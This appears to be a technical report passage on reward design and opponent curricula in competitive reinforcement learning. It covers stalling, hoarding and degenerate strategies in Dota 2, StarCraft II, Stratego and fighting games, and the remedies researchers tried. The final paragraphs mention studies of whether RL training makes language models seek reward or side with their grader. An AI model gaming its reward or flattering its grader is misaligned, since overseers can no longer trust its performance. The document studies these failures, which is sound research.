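OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019, used a reward that was not potential-based. In Dota 2, a team of five heroes wins by destroying the main building in the enemy team's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) lists 21 kinds of event that earned or lost points. A win was worth 5 to each hero, and each unit of gold was worth 0.006 to the hero who collected it, so before later adjustments about 830 gold was worth as much as a win. Heroes kept these points after spending or losing the gold, so the rewards did not cancel out. Huang and colleagues compare their MicroRTS reward, which has the same weakness, to this one.

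One adjustment was to subtract the enemies' average reward from each hero's own. Berner and colleagues explain that only one team can win, so anything that benefits one team hurts the other.

Subtracting the opponent's harvest reward from each player's own ends mutual hoarding, as the table of two hoarders showed, because each player then receives 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 per step. But if the opponent harvests nothing, the agent still receives 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 per step, and waiting is still worth twice as much as a win. The subtraction stops the hoarding only if the opponent harvests at least half as fast as the agent.

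Self-play makes this condition easy to meet, because a copy of the agent usually harvests about as fast as the original. A passive or random opponent may not meet it, and an opponent that has lost all its workers does not, because it earns nothing. An agent can therefore destroy all the enemy's workers, leave its base standing and hoard in safety. The subtraction also encourages the agent to destroy the workers, because stopping the enemy from harvesting earns the agent as much reward as harvesting the same amount itself.

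### Reducing rewards as the game goes on

Berner and colleagues also reduced every reward except the one for winning or losing as the game went on. They multiplied a reward received at time T by:

0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

The multiplier is 0.6 after 10 minutes, 0.36 after 20 and about 0.22 after 30. It was meant to keep the agents from neglecting the opening, not to prevent hoarding. Heroes become much stronger during a game, so without the multiplier the last part would produce far more reward than the first.

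The same formula should discourage hoarding late in a game. After 30 minutes, a hero has to collect about 3,900 gold to match the reward for a win, instead of 830. In the hoarding example, an agent facing a passive opponent should attack once harvesting earns less than 0.1 per step. The multiplier reduces the harvesting reward from 0.2 to 0.1 per step after about 13.6 minutes, so the agent would hoard until then and finish the game afterwards. Without the multiplier, it would never finish. The formula does not discourage stalling by an agent that earns no reward while it waits.

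OpenAI Five did finish games, beating the champions in 38 minutes and then in 21. But its success cannot show which part of the reward mattered, because Berner and colleagues set many details of the system without testing each one. It is also weak evidence about hoarding money, because scripts bought the heroes' items on a fixed schedule and the agents had little opportunity to hoard gold.

In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues trained an agent only on winning and losing, with no shaped rewards. They also extended its horizon, roughly the time over which future rewards matter, from 3 minutes to an hour. The agent learned much more slowly, but to their surprise it came to beat a scripted program consistently. It played the opening less well and had learned to coordinate its fights nearer the end of the game. Self-play on outcome reward alone can produce an agent that wins long games,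 at least with OpenAI's resources.

### Step costs

The most direct way to discourage waiting is to charge for it. In the attack-or-wait model, a cost of k per step of waiting makes attacking the better choice once

k > c − (1 − γ)A − γh(A + L)

where A is the value of attacking, c the reward for waiting, h the opponent's chance of ending the game and L the penalty for losing. For the hoarder with a passive opponent, k has to exceed 0.1, half of what it earns by harvesting. For two hoarders who can each win 80% of their attacks, it has to exceed 0.14. An agent with γ = 1 that merely dawdles before a certain win will stop for any cost above zero.

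At γ = 0.99, a penalty of only about 0.006 per step makes the outmatched agent attack, although it wins just one attack in ten. The penalty doesn't improve its attacks, so it just loses nine games out of ten sooner. With γ = 1 and a draw after 100 steps, a penalty of 0.003 is enough to make it attack, even though waiting gives it better results on average.

A larger per-step penalty can make an agent lose on purpose. Suppose γ is 1, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the agent has a certain win that takes 500 steps. At a penalty of 0.005 per step, that win is worth 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, while losing immediately is worth −1, so the agent should give up the win. A designer can rule this out by keeping the total penalty over the longest possible game below the smallest gap between two results. For a 100-step game with a gap of 1 between a loss and a draw, the penalty must be below 0.01 per step.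 But the outmatched agent already takes bad gambles at 0.003, and this rule does not prevent them.

Step penalties affect behaviour because they are not potential-based. If every unfinished position had a potential of 1 and every finished one a potential of 0, then at γ = 0.99 potential-based shaping would subtract 0.01 from the reward at each step before the last and 1 at the last step. The discounted total would always be a loss of exactly 1, so the agent would gain nothing by finishing sooner. An ordinary step penalty leaves out most of the final deduction, so the agent loses less in a shorter game.

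Penalties for acting, unlike penalties for time, risk making an agent passive, because it can avoid them by doing nothing. The action costs in MiniHedgemony led to passive play.

### Time penalties and fighting styles

Fighting games offer some practical experience with time penalties. Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019), in *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained three agents for duels in Blade & Soul. Each player tries to reduce the other's health to zero within three minutes, or 1,800 steps. All three agents received 10 for a win, −10 for a loss and further points for changes in health, which also ran from 0 to 10. Three more terms set their styles:

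| Term | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Penalty per step | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Weight on own health : opponent's health | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
| Penalty for distance from the opponent | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |

The aggressive agent's time penalty adds up to 14.4 over a full match, more than the reward for a win. But with the discount factor of 0.995 that Oh and colleagues used, the discounted total of the remaining penalties never exceeds 1.6. Losing brings an immediate penalty of 10 points, so the agent had no reason to lose on purpose.

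The three agents trained against current and past versions of one another. They won 62% of their games against five professional players, and the aggressive agent beat every professional it faced. So an agent trained with a time penalty can still play very well. It is unclear how much the penalty contributed, because the aggressive and defensive agents differed in all three reward terms.

Oh and colleagues took care not to discourage useful waiting. In records of human matches, players most often chose to use no skill, because they were saving their skills for when they needed them. The researchers therefore let the agents choose to wait too. They removed only the steps on which an agent had no skill available, since it could not learn from those steps when waiting was wise.

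The weights on health also affect passivity. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward for five fighting games that multiplies damage dealt by a number λ and subtracts damage received. The default λ is 3 in Street Fighter II, Fatal Fury 2 and Mortal Kombat, and 1 in the other two games. If each player loses 10 points of health in an exchange of blows, both receive a reward of 20 at λ = 3, 0 at λ = 1 and −5 at λ = 0.5. Two learners with a λ below 1 therefore do better on average by avoiding each other, while a high λ rewards them for fights that bring neither closer to winning. The 6:4 weighting of the defensive Blade & Soul agent corresponds to a λ of about 0.67.

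A designer should sometimes leave out a step penalty, because running out the clock can be a legitimate way to win. Halina and Guzdial (2022), in *Diversity-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Multidimensional Difficulty for Fighting Game AI*, omitted it from their main method for this reason, although they had found it necessary to stop stalling in agents with hand-written rewards. They trained agents against an opponent that chose its actions at random. The agents could see the remaining time and received 1,000 for a win and −1,000 for a loss. Three agents with different styles learned to win under this reward, and did better than the agents with hand-written rewards. This shows that agents can learn to beat a random opponent without a step penalty, but not that the penalty did harm, because the two groups differed in much more than the penalty.

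### Changing the score for a timeout

When an agent stalls to get a draw at the time limit, the designer can lower the reward for a draw. In the 100-step example with γ = 1, the outmatched agent should attack once that reward is lowered from 0 to below about −0.45.

As a side effect, agents undervalue real draws. If a draw scores −0.5, an agent that could certainly hold one should instead take any attack with more than a 25% chance of winning. With a draw at 0, the attack would need more than a 50% chance. This would make the agent worse at a game such as chess, where a draw against a stronger player is a good result, but it would do little harm in a game where the time limit exists only to save computing time.

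Lowering the score for a draw also changes self-play. The two players' scores now sum to −1 after a draw but still sum to zero when one player wins, so a draw becomes the worst joint result. In four-player Pommerman, by contrast, players did better on average by drawing.

Lengthening the time limit is a milder change, but it does not help when discounting alone makes waiting worthwhile, and it gives an agent that hoards resources more time to collect them.

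### Rewarding faster wins

An agent that stalls when it is winning needs an incentive to win quickly. Schmidt and colleagues compared several rewards in their game with two chess kings, where agents rewarded only for the result had taken a long time to stop timing out.

The simplest alternative shrinks the reward linearly with the length of the game, from 1 for an immediate win or −1 for an immediate loss to 0 for a game that lasts the full 180 moves. Agents trained this way soon played perfectly. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the designer has to choose how much speed is worth, and that in this test the training reward was also the measure of success.

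Their own method needs only a ranking of results, with quick wins at the top, then slow wins, draws, slow losses and finally quick losses. It works as follows:

1. The program keeps the results of the last 125 self-play games.
2. When a new game ends, it finds the fraction f of those games that ended worse for a player on the same side.
3. The player receives 2f − 1, so a result better than all the others earns almost 1 and a result worse than all the others earns −1.

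The network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and the number of moves left if the game is won or lost. The program then uses the current ranking to convert these estimates into a value. The network doesn't predict the reward directly because these rewards change as the agents improve.

At first the agent played at random because it had no earlier results to compare with. Once it had some, it quickly learned to play well. Another version added a bonus for any win, however slow. It learned faster at first but then got stuck for a time. This seems to have been the agent that kept delaying theoretically won games until they timed out, so even a reward for speed did not stop the stalling right away.

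Rewards for speed can also encourage gambling. Under the straight-line reward, a certain win at move 60 is worth 0.67. An attack at move 20 that wins 90% of the time and otherwise loses is worth 0.71, so the agent should choose the attack. The ranking can encourage gambling even more. If half of the recent games were wins, a win slower than all of them earns about 0. The agent should give up that win for any chance above 50% of the fastest win, even if it would otherwise get the fastest loss. The bonus that Schmidt and colleagues used raises this threshold to about 67%, which reduces the gambling but doesn't eliminate it.

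Under these rewards, a slower loss ranks higher. This is sensible in chess endgames, where an opponent's mistake may save a stubborn defender, but it also makes stalling more attractive to the outmatched agent. In the 100-step example, the straight-line reward raises the value of holding out from −0.63 to −0.37, while an immediate attack is still worth −0.80.

Other programs use a smaller preference for speed or margin, or apply it elsewhere. According to Schmidt and colleagues, the Go program KataGo adds a hand-tuned reward for winning by more points. Another, SAI, awards imaginary points to the losing side, so the leader has to extend its lead to stay ahead. The chess program Leela Chess Zero, like AlphaZero, originally had no preference for faster wins. Its developers later added an estimate of the moves left, which lets the program choose the quicker of two moves with almost the same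 chance of winning. Using the estimate only for such near-equal moves limits how much the program can lower its chance of winning to finish sooner.

### Corrections after training

DeepMind's DeepNash learned the board game Stratego by self-play. Each player has 40 pieces, whose identities are hidden from the other, and tries to capture the enemy flag. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players. But it often threatened a weaker enemy piece repeatedly by moving its own piece back and forth between two squares, which the rules allow up to a point. Human opponents found this annoying, and it led to draws in some games that DeepNash could have won.

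Perolat and colleagues corrected this without retraining the network. One correction limits pointless threats. DeepNash may move back and forth three times to threaten a piece. After that, whenever it makes a threat with the same pieces in the same place and the enemy retreats, it may not immediately repeat the threat unless it has no alternative. The restriction applies only to DeepNash.

The other correction distorts its sense of time. A Stratego game is drawn if too many moves pass without an attack, and the network receives a number r that rises from 0 after an attack to 1 when the draw is declared. Perolat and colleagues replaced it with:

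r′ = 1 − (1 − r)²

DeepNash's input shows only a quarter of the time remaining when half is actually left, and a twenty-fifth when a fifth is left. The agent therefore acts as though it has to attack soon to avoid a draw.

Distorting the remaining time shown to an agent works only if the agent can see that time and has learned to hurry when little is left. It also suits an agent that expects to win. The outmatched agent in the attack-or-wait model, with γ = 1, should attack if more than 160 steps remain and hold out for the draw otherwise. With a 250-step limit and 200 steps left, the same distortion would show it only 160, so it would start to stall too early. DeepNash won most of its games, so the distortion was more likely to help it.

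DeepNash was also vulnerable in long games. It chooses its moves partly at random, because a predictable player is easy to exploit in a game with hidden pieces, and it gave small probabilities to obvious blunders. An opponent who noticed this could stall by avoiding attacks and making harmless moves until DeepNash made a mistake. An agent with a 0.1% chance of a blunder on each move has a 63% chance of making at least one in 1,000 moves, and a Stratego game can last 2,000. Perolat and colleagues removed moves with a probability below 3% and rounded the remaining probabilities, which makes stalling less effective.

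These corrections take little effort and target behaviour that people have observed. But they don't change how the network ranks actions, so an agent barred from one kind of repetition may switch to another that the rule does not cover.

### What each change cures

The changes address different causes, and the table compares them on the report's simple examples as well as on the trials.

| Change | Can stop | Leaves | Possible side effect |
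|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Hoarding for shaped reward | Stalling that the outcome reward favours | A poor potential slows learning or leads to a worse equilibrium |
| Subtracting the opponent's reward | Hoarding by both players | Hoarding against an opponent that earns nothing | Crippling the opponent without finishing it |
| Reducing shaped rewards over time | Endless hoarding | Hoarding early in the game | Less guidance late in the game |
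| Step cost | Any waiting, if the cost is high enough | The lack of skill behind some stalling | Reckless attacks or deliberate defeat |
| Lower score for a timeout | Holding out for a draw | Hoarding that earns more than a win | Giving up good draws |
| Reward for faster wins | Dawdling when ahead | Failure to find any win | Gambling when ahead, stalling when behind |
| Limits added after training | Particular repeated moves | The learned preference for them | Misjudging the time left |

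Potential-based shaping has the strongest guarantee, so it is a sensible replacement for rewarding each harvest or soldier. A small preference for faster wins can then deal with stalling. Subtracting the opponent's reward is most useful in self-play and least useful against passive opponents, against whom hoarding is safest.

None of these changes directly improves an outmatched agent's attacks, but a step penalty makes it attack, which gives it practice. In the example with γ = 0.99, a penalty of slightly more than 0.006 per step is enough at first. The designer could remove it once the agent wins a quarter of its attacks, because attacking is then the better choice even without the penalty. Whether the agent reaches that win rate depends on having an opponent it can sometimes beat.

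## Trials of changes to the opponents

Changing the opponent can make hoarding a bad strategy even if the reward stays the same. In the earlier hoarding example, waiting forever is worth 20 against a passive opponent but only about 0.07 against one that ends the game on 2% of steps. Winning at once is worth 10 against either opponent.

If the agent cannot tell dangerous opponents from passive ones, it should attack at once when about half or more of them are dangerous. If a fraction q are passive, waiting forever returns 20q + 0.07(1 − q) on average, which exceeds the 10 from attacking at once only when q is above about one half. No intermediate delay does better than the better of these two options.

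Stronger opponents can also make hoarding more attractive, because they usually defend better. If every attack succeeds, hoarding becomes unprofitable once the opponent ends the game on about 0.5% of steps. If better defence cuts the success rate to 50%, that threshold rises to 2%.

### Several difficulty levels

A simple way to vary the opponents is to draw them at random from programs of different strength. In *TSTARBOTS*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2018) did this with the built-in players of StarCraft II, choosing level 1, 2, 4, 6, 9 or 10 with equal probability before each game. Their agent, TStarBot1, received 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. DeepMind's 2017 agents had never won a game under the same reward. TStarBot1 had an easier task because it chose among ready-made actions, such as constructing a particular building or attacking a region, instead of having to learn the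 individual commands.

An agent that picked these actions at random scored 13.3% against level 1, with a tie counted as half a win, and 0% against every other level. An agent at the start of training that meets level 1 in a sixth of its games therefore wins or ties roughly 2% to 4% of all its games, which gives it some results other than losses to learn from. If it had played only level 10, it would have lost almost every game.

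TStarBot1 learned to beat the levels roughly in order of difficulty. It reached a 75% score against level 2 after about 60,000 games, level 6 after 1.6 million and level 10 after 7 million. The best version scored 81% against level 10 and at least 90% against each of the others.

The agent learned two styles of play. In one, it attacked as early as possible with a few soldiers. In the other, it built up its economy and attacked only once it had a strong army. The second style involves gathering a lot of resources, but it isn't hoarding, because the agent uses them to attack.

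The experiment cannot show that the mixture of levels prevented stalling, because Sun and colleagues did not train a comparison agent against a single level. The score also counts ties as half wins, so it does not show how many games ran out of time. A score of 81% could mean 81% wins and 19% losses, or 62% wins and 38% ties.

In an informal test against human players, TStarBot1 won 2 games and lost 9. It lost consistently once a player noticed that it tended to rush with Zerglings, which are cheap, fast soldiers. Sun and colleagues suggest that the built-in players, which come in ten difficulty levels, use a much narrower range of strategies than people do, and that the agent explored too little to discover advanced units.

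### Opponents near the learner's level

Drawing opponents with equal probability also wastes games. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues note in *Minimax Exploiter* (2024) that an opponent that is too strong can keep an agent from learning, and one that is too weak can leave it with a poor strategy. A training program can avoid both problems by estimating the agent's chance p of beating each opponent and choosing each opponent with probability proportional to a weight such as p(1 − p).

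If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, p(1 − p) is the variance of the result. It is largest when the agent wins half its games and zero when the result is certain. Weighting opponents by this variance is useful because the agent learns by comparing the results of different moves, and it learns little when every game ends the same way. The table shows how often an agent would meet each of five opponents under this weighting, equal weighting, and weighting by (1 − p)², which gives the most weight to the hardest opponents.

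| Agent's chance of winning | Equal weights | p(1 − p) | (1 − p)² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 20% | 21% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 20% | 58% | 12% |
| 10% | 20% | 21% | 39% |
| 0% | 20% | 0% | 48% |

In the earlier example with γ = 0.99, attacking was better than stalling only if at least a quarter of attacks succeeded. If p is also the chance that an attack succeeds, an outmatched agent plays 79% of its games against opponents worth attacking under the p(1 − p) rule, 60% under equal weights, and only 13% under (1 − p)². An agent like this can therefore learn to stall if the rule favours the hardest opponents.

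Draws complicate these rules. Suppose the agent and one opponent always draw because they reach the time limit. If a draw counts as half a win, p is 0.5 and the opponent gets the highest possible weight under p(1 − p), although the agent learns nothing from the results. If only wins count, p is 0 and the agent never meets this opponent again, so it never learns to break the deadlock. A designer who worries about stalling should therefore record draws separately.

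Large projects often use curricula of this general kind. Sullivan (2025) notes in *Applying Policy Gradient Methods to Open-Ended Domains* that the projects on StarCraft II, Dota 2, Minecraft and Gran Turismo all used curricula, but that systematic studies of curricula are limited and rarely go beyond toy environments.

### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar combined several ways of choosing opponents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league of three kinds of agent. The training worked as follows:

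1. A network for each of the game's three races learned to imitate people from a collection of 971,000 recorded games. All the league's agents started from these networks.
2. Three main agents, one for each race, learned to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against frozen agents from the whole league. The remaining 15% were against past exploiters and older main agents that they could no longer beat. If there were none, they played current main agents instead.
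3. Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents. An exploiter that won less than 20% of its games could practise on older versions of the main agents, chosen by the p(1 − p) rule.
4. Six league exploiters played against frozen agents from the whole league and looked for strategies that none of them could beat.
5. The program regularly froze copies of all these agents and added them to the league. It copied an exploiter once it won more than 70% of its games against its targets, or after a fixed amount of training.
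6. After copying a main exploiter, the program reset it to the imitation network. It reset a league exploiter a quarter of the time. Main agents never started again.

Google DeepMind (2019) compares the exploiters to friends who help a player improve by exposing flaws, even if their own strategies wouldn't beat everyone.

The main agents chose frozen opponents using weights of the form (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the main agent's probability of beating the opponent and a larger k puts more emphasis on the hardest opponents. In a large pool, this makes the main agents play a rare but effective exploiter more often than they would with equal weights. Suppose the league has 900 members and the main agent beats 899 of them 90% of the time but the last one only 10% of the time. It would play that last opponent in about 0.1% of games with equal weights and about 8% with k = 2.

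Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of this design in a simpler setting with one map and one race. The table lists the main agents' ratings and, where reported, their lowest win rate against any of their past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---:|---:|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
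| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current version, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |
| The same, with main exploiters | 1,693 | Not reported |
| The same, with both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | Not reported |

An agent trained only against its current version became strong but forgot how to beat some of its predecessors. Adding past versions as opponents hardly changed the rating but greatly reduced the forgetting. The exploiters accounted for most of the remaining gain, but they required extra agents. If the limit on training applied to each agent separately, part of that gain may have come from more computing power.

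Human data mattered even more than the exploiters. An agent trained without it reached a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for the version that used it fully. On the same scale, a program that never acts scores 0 and the built-in "very easy" player scores 418. The paper does not describe how the weak agent behaved, but its rating shows that good rules for choosing opponents are little help to an agent that cannot yet play. The full AlphaStar started with a network that could already build an army and win, so its success is not evidence that a league would have stopped the 2017 agents from stalling.

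The finished version of AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players. Its opponents did not know they were facing it, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these matches did not directly test whether someone could exploit the system by playing it repeatedly.

### Cheaper leagues, or none

Each of the 12 agents in AlphaStar's league trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips. Bairamian and colleagues point out that a game studio cannot wait weeks for an agent when designers may change the game daily. Exploiters are a particular bottleneck because weaknesses become harder to find as the main agent improves.

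Bairamian and colleagues help exploiters learn faster by letting them use the main agent's own estimate of who is winning. On each step, an exploiter receives a small bonus if its last move made the main agent's prospects look bad, so it can learn from individual moves without waiting for the final result. These exploiters learned faster than ordinary ones in tic-tac-toe, Connect 4 and a boxing game. They were also used in a full league for the commercial fighting game For Honor, where Bairamian and colleagues report that the exploiters outperformed strong alternatives.

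The bonus could itself have caused stalling. In the boxing game, it was about 0.005 per step when the main agent predicted a certain loss. With a discount factor of 0.995, an exploiter that held such a position forever would receive a discounted total of almost 1, about the same as the reward for winning. Bairamian and colleagues prevent this by shifting the bonus so that it is never positive. Holding a won position then earns no bonus, and waiting in any other position gives a small negative reward, like a step penalty.

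Some agents have learned to play two-player games very well without a league. Bairamian and colleagues contrast leagues with DeepNash, the Stratego program, which searches for an equilibrium directly by limiting how far the policy can move during training. The Generals.io agent beat the best human players after training only against the current version of itself.

Nobody in these projects trained the same agent with and without a league and compared how often it stalled, so the results do not show that a league is useless against stalling. DeepNash still drew some games it could have won because it kept repeating the same threat. The StarCraft comparison suggests that exploiters can make an agent stronger, but it measured ratings, not how often games timed out.

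### Finding varied strategies

A large pool of opponents can still lack variety. In *A New Challenge*, Müller-Brockhausen, Preuss and Plaat (2020) trained agents to play Tetris Link, a board game in which players score by connecting blocks. In self-play, the agents soon began repeating the same game. The researchers then trained five agents against one another in random order. These agents improved for about 1.5 million steps and then got worse.

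In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) produce varied strategies by temporarily changing the reward. They draw several random sets of weights for the game's events and train a pair of agents on each set. They then test all the pairs under the original reward and continue training the best one. The other strategies can serve as opponents for a new agent.

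Tang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game where two players each choose a risky or a safe action. Each receives 4 if both take the risk and 1 if both play safe. If only one takes the risk, that player loses 10 and the other receives 3. They prove a bound that implies ordinary training from a random start leads both players to take the risk at most 16% of the time. With ten randomly chosen rewards, their method finds this outcome at least 99% of the time.

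However, the outcome that gives the players the most reward may not be the one the designer wants. The two hoarders described earlier face a game of the same form, in which both get more reward from a truce than from fighting, so choosing the pair with the highest reward would select the truce. In a competitive game, it is safer to use the method to find varied opponents than to choose the final strategy.

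Tang and colleagues also trained agents this way. In a small hunting game, they selected a range of opponents, including some that chased a monster, some that avoided the other player and some that ate only apples. The learner had a memory but was not told which opponent it faced, so it had to work this out during play. It adapted to similar opponents that it had not met in training.

They repeated the test in Agar.io, where players grow by eating smaller cells, and switched the opponent halfway through each game. When a cooperative opponent became competitive, the adaptive agent averaged 0.7 points in the second half, compared with −0.2 for an agent that always cooperated and 0.8 for one that always competed. After the opposite switch, the adaptive agent averaged 2.5, compared with 3.6 for the agent that always cooperated and 1.1 for the one that always competed. Each figure comes from only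 three training runs.

### Opponents and tasks made to order

A training program can also create challenges to suit the learner. PAIRED, a method that Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a task-setter together with two players, called the protagonist and the antagonist. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to improve, and the antagonist provides a standard of comparison. The task-setter's reward is:

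regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

The antagonist is also trained to increase this difference, and the protagonist is trained to reduce it. The regret is 0 if a task is impossible, because both score 0, or if it is trivial, because both score 1. A task that the antagonist completes 90% of the time and the protagonist 40% of the time gives a regret of 0.5. The task-setter is therefore rewarded for setting tasks that are possible but that the protagonist has not yet mastered.

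In principle, the same measure could pick out opponents that expose stalling. If a win scores 1 and a draw 0, an opponent that the antagonist beats but the protagonist only draws with has a regret of 1, the highest possible when neither player loses. But if both players stall, the regret is 0 and the task-setter gains nothing by choosing that opponent.

Dharna and colleagues recount that PAIRED failed in an experiment with a simulated robot learning to move. The task-setter could disturb the robot by changing a joint's resistance during each attempt. It appeared to disturb the protagonist much more strongly than the antagonist, which widened the gap between their scores without giving the protagonist a useful task.

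The researchers never established how the task-setter told the two players apart. The players may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's position revealed which one was in control. The antagonist may even have learned to return to positions that the task-setter could recognise. Choosing the disturbances before each attempt and using the same ones for both players should prevent the task-setter from favouring one of them, but the disturbances would no longer respond to the robot's movements.

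### What is missing from the pool

Every method described here depends on the opponents it can find or create. If they all share a weakness, the agent has no reason to learn to exploit it, and may share it too. In AlphaStar, every agent began by imitating recorded human games, which gave the league a good range of human strategies but may have left out others. Resetting an exploiter to the same starting network helps it look for a new strategy but doesn't guarantee it will find one.

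The training pool may lack opponents that only wait. Exploiters are trained to win, so their training is unlikely to produce harmless opponents that refuse to finish a game. An agent trained against exploiters may learn to defend well against attacks but still have trouble finishing off a player who hides. Adding a few deliberately passive opponents to the pool would give the agent practice at this, provided the reward makes finishing worthwhile.

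Adding opponents also has a drawback even when computing power is plentiful. If the total number of games stays fixed, an agent with 1,000 equally likely opponents plays each one only a tenth as often as it would with 100. Weighting the choice of opponents helps, but the program first has to play enough games to estimate the weights. Tests with adversarial policies have shown that even a well-trained agent can lose to an opponent unlike any it has met.

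### When the reward is still wrong

Stronger opponents can mask the effects of a faulty reward without correcting it. An agent that has learned to recognise its opponents could fight the dangerous ones and still hoard against the passive ones, so tests against only strong players would not reveal the problem.

How dangerous the opponent must be also depends on the size of the fault in the reward. In the hoarding example, if the reward for each step of waiting doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, an opponent has to end the game on about 1.5% of steps, instead of 0.5%, to make hoarding unprofitable. If the reward for harvesting is large enough, no realistic opponent will be dangerous enough to stop the hoarding.

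Varied training can even uncover such a fault, as it did in Tang and colleagues' version of Agar.io with no penalty for losing mass. A player gained points by eating part of the other player, who lost no points. Some pairs learned to take turns letting each other eat pieces of themselves, so the same mass earned points repeatedly. The best pair combined this trick with hunting together and averaged 8.9 points each. Pairs trained in parallel on the original reward averaged 3.3 and never learned to cooperate. Tang and colleagues present the trick as a surprising new strategy, but it would be degenerate in a game meant to be a contest.

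In Tetris Link, another agent learned to block its opponent instead of scoring. Its reward was its lead in points plus a bonus for connected blocks. Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues attribute this to the part of the reward that subtracted the opponent's score. The bonus may also have contributed, since it could keep the reward positive while the agent was losing. For example, an agent that trailed by 3 points but had 10 connected blocks would receive a positive reward, whichever opponent it faced.

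*Physics of RL*, an essay built on a toy model, puts forward the hypothesis that more varied training may also favour the pursuit of reward itself. In the model, if training is varied enough, reasoning about how to get reward can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first. A toy model can show that this is possible, but not how often it happens in practice.

To see how variety could have this effect, suppose an agent plays 1,000 training games. If it faces a single opponent, it can use all 1,000 games to practise a trick that works only on that opponent. If it faces 100 equally common opponents, it can practise each such trick in only about 10 games, but it can still use a general strategy in all 1,000. That general strategy might be sound play, or it might be hoarding if the reward for harvesting is too high and most opponents leave the agent time to harvest.

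To test ideas like this, researchers need to measure what training favours. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for describing which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

Experiments with language models give mixed evidence on whether training makes them seek reward. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in July 2026 that reinforcement learning can make a model side more with whatever it believes its grader prefers. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a small study of the open model Olmo 3, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect and did not find it. Neither study tests the hypothesis about variety. Testing it would require training similar agents on more and less varied sets of opponents or tasks with the same amount of computing power.
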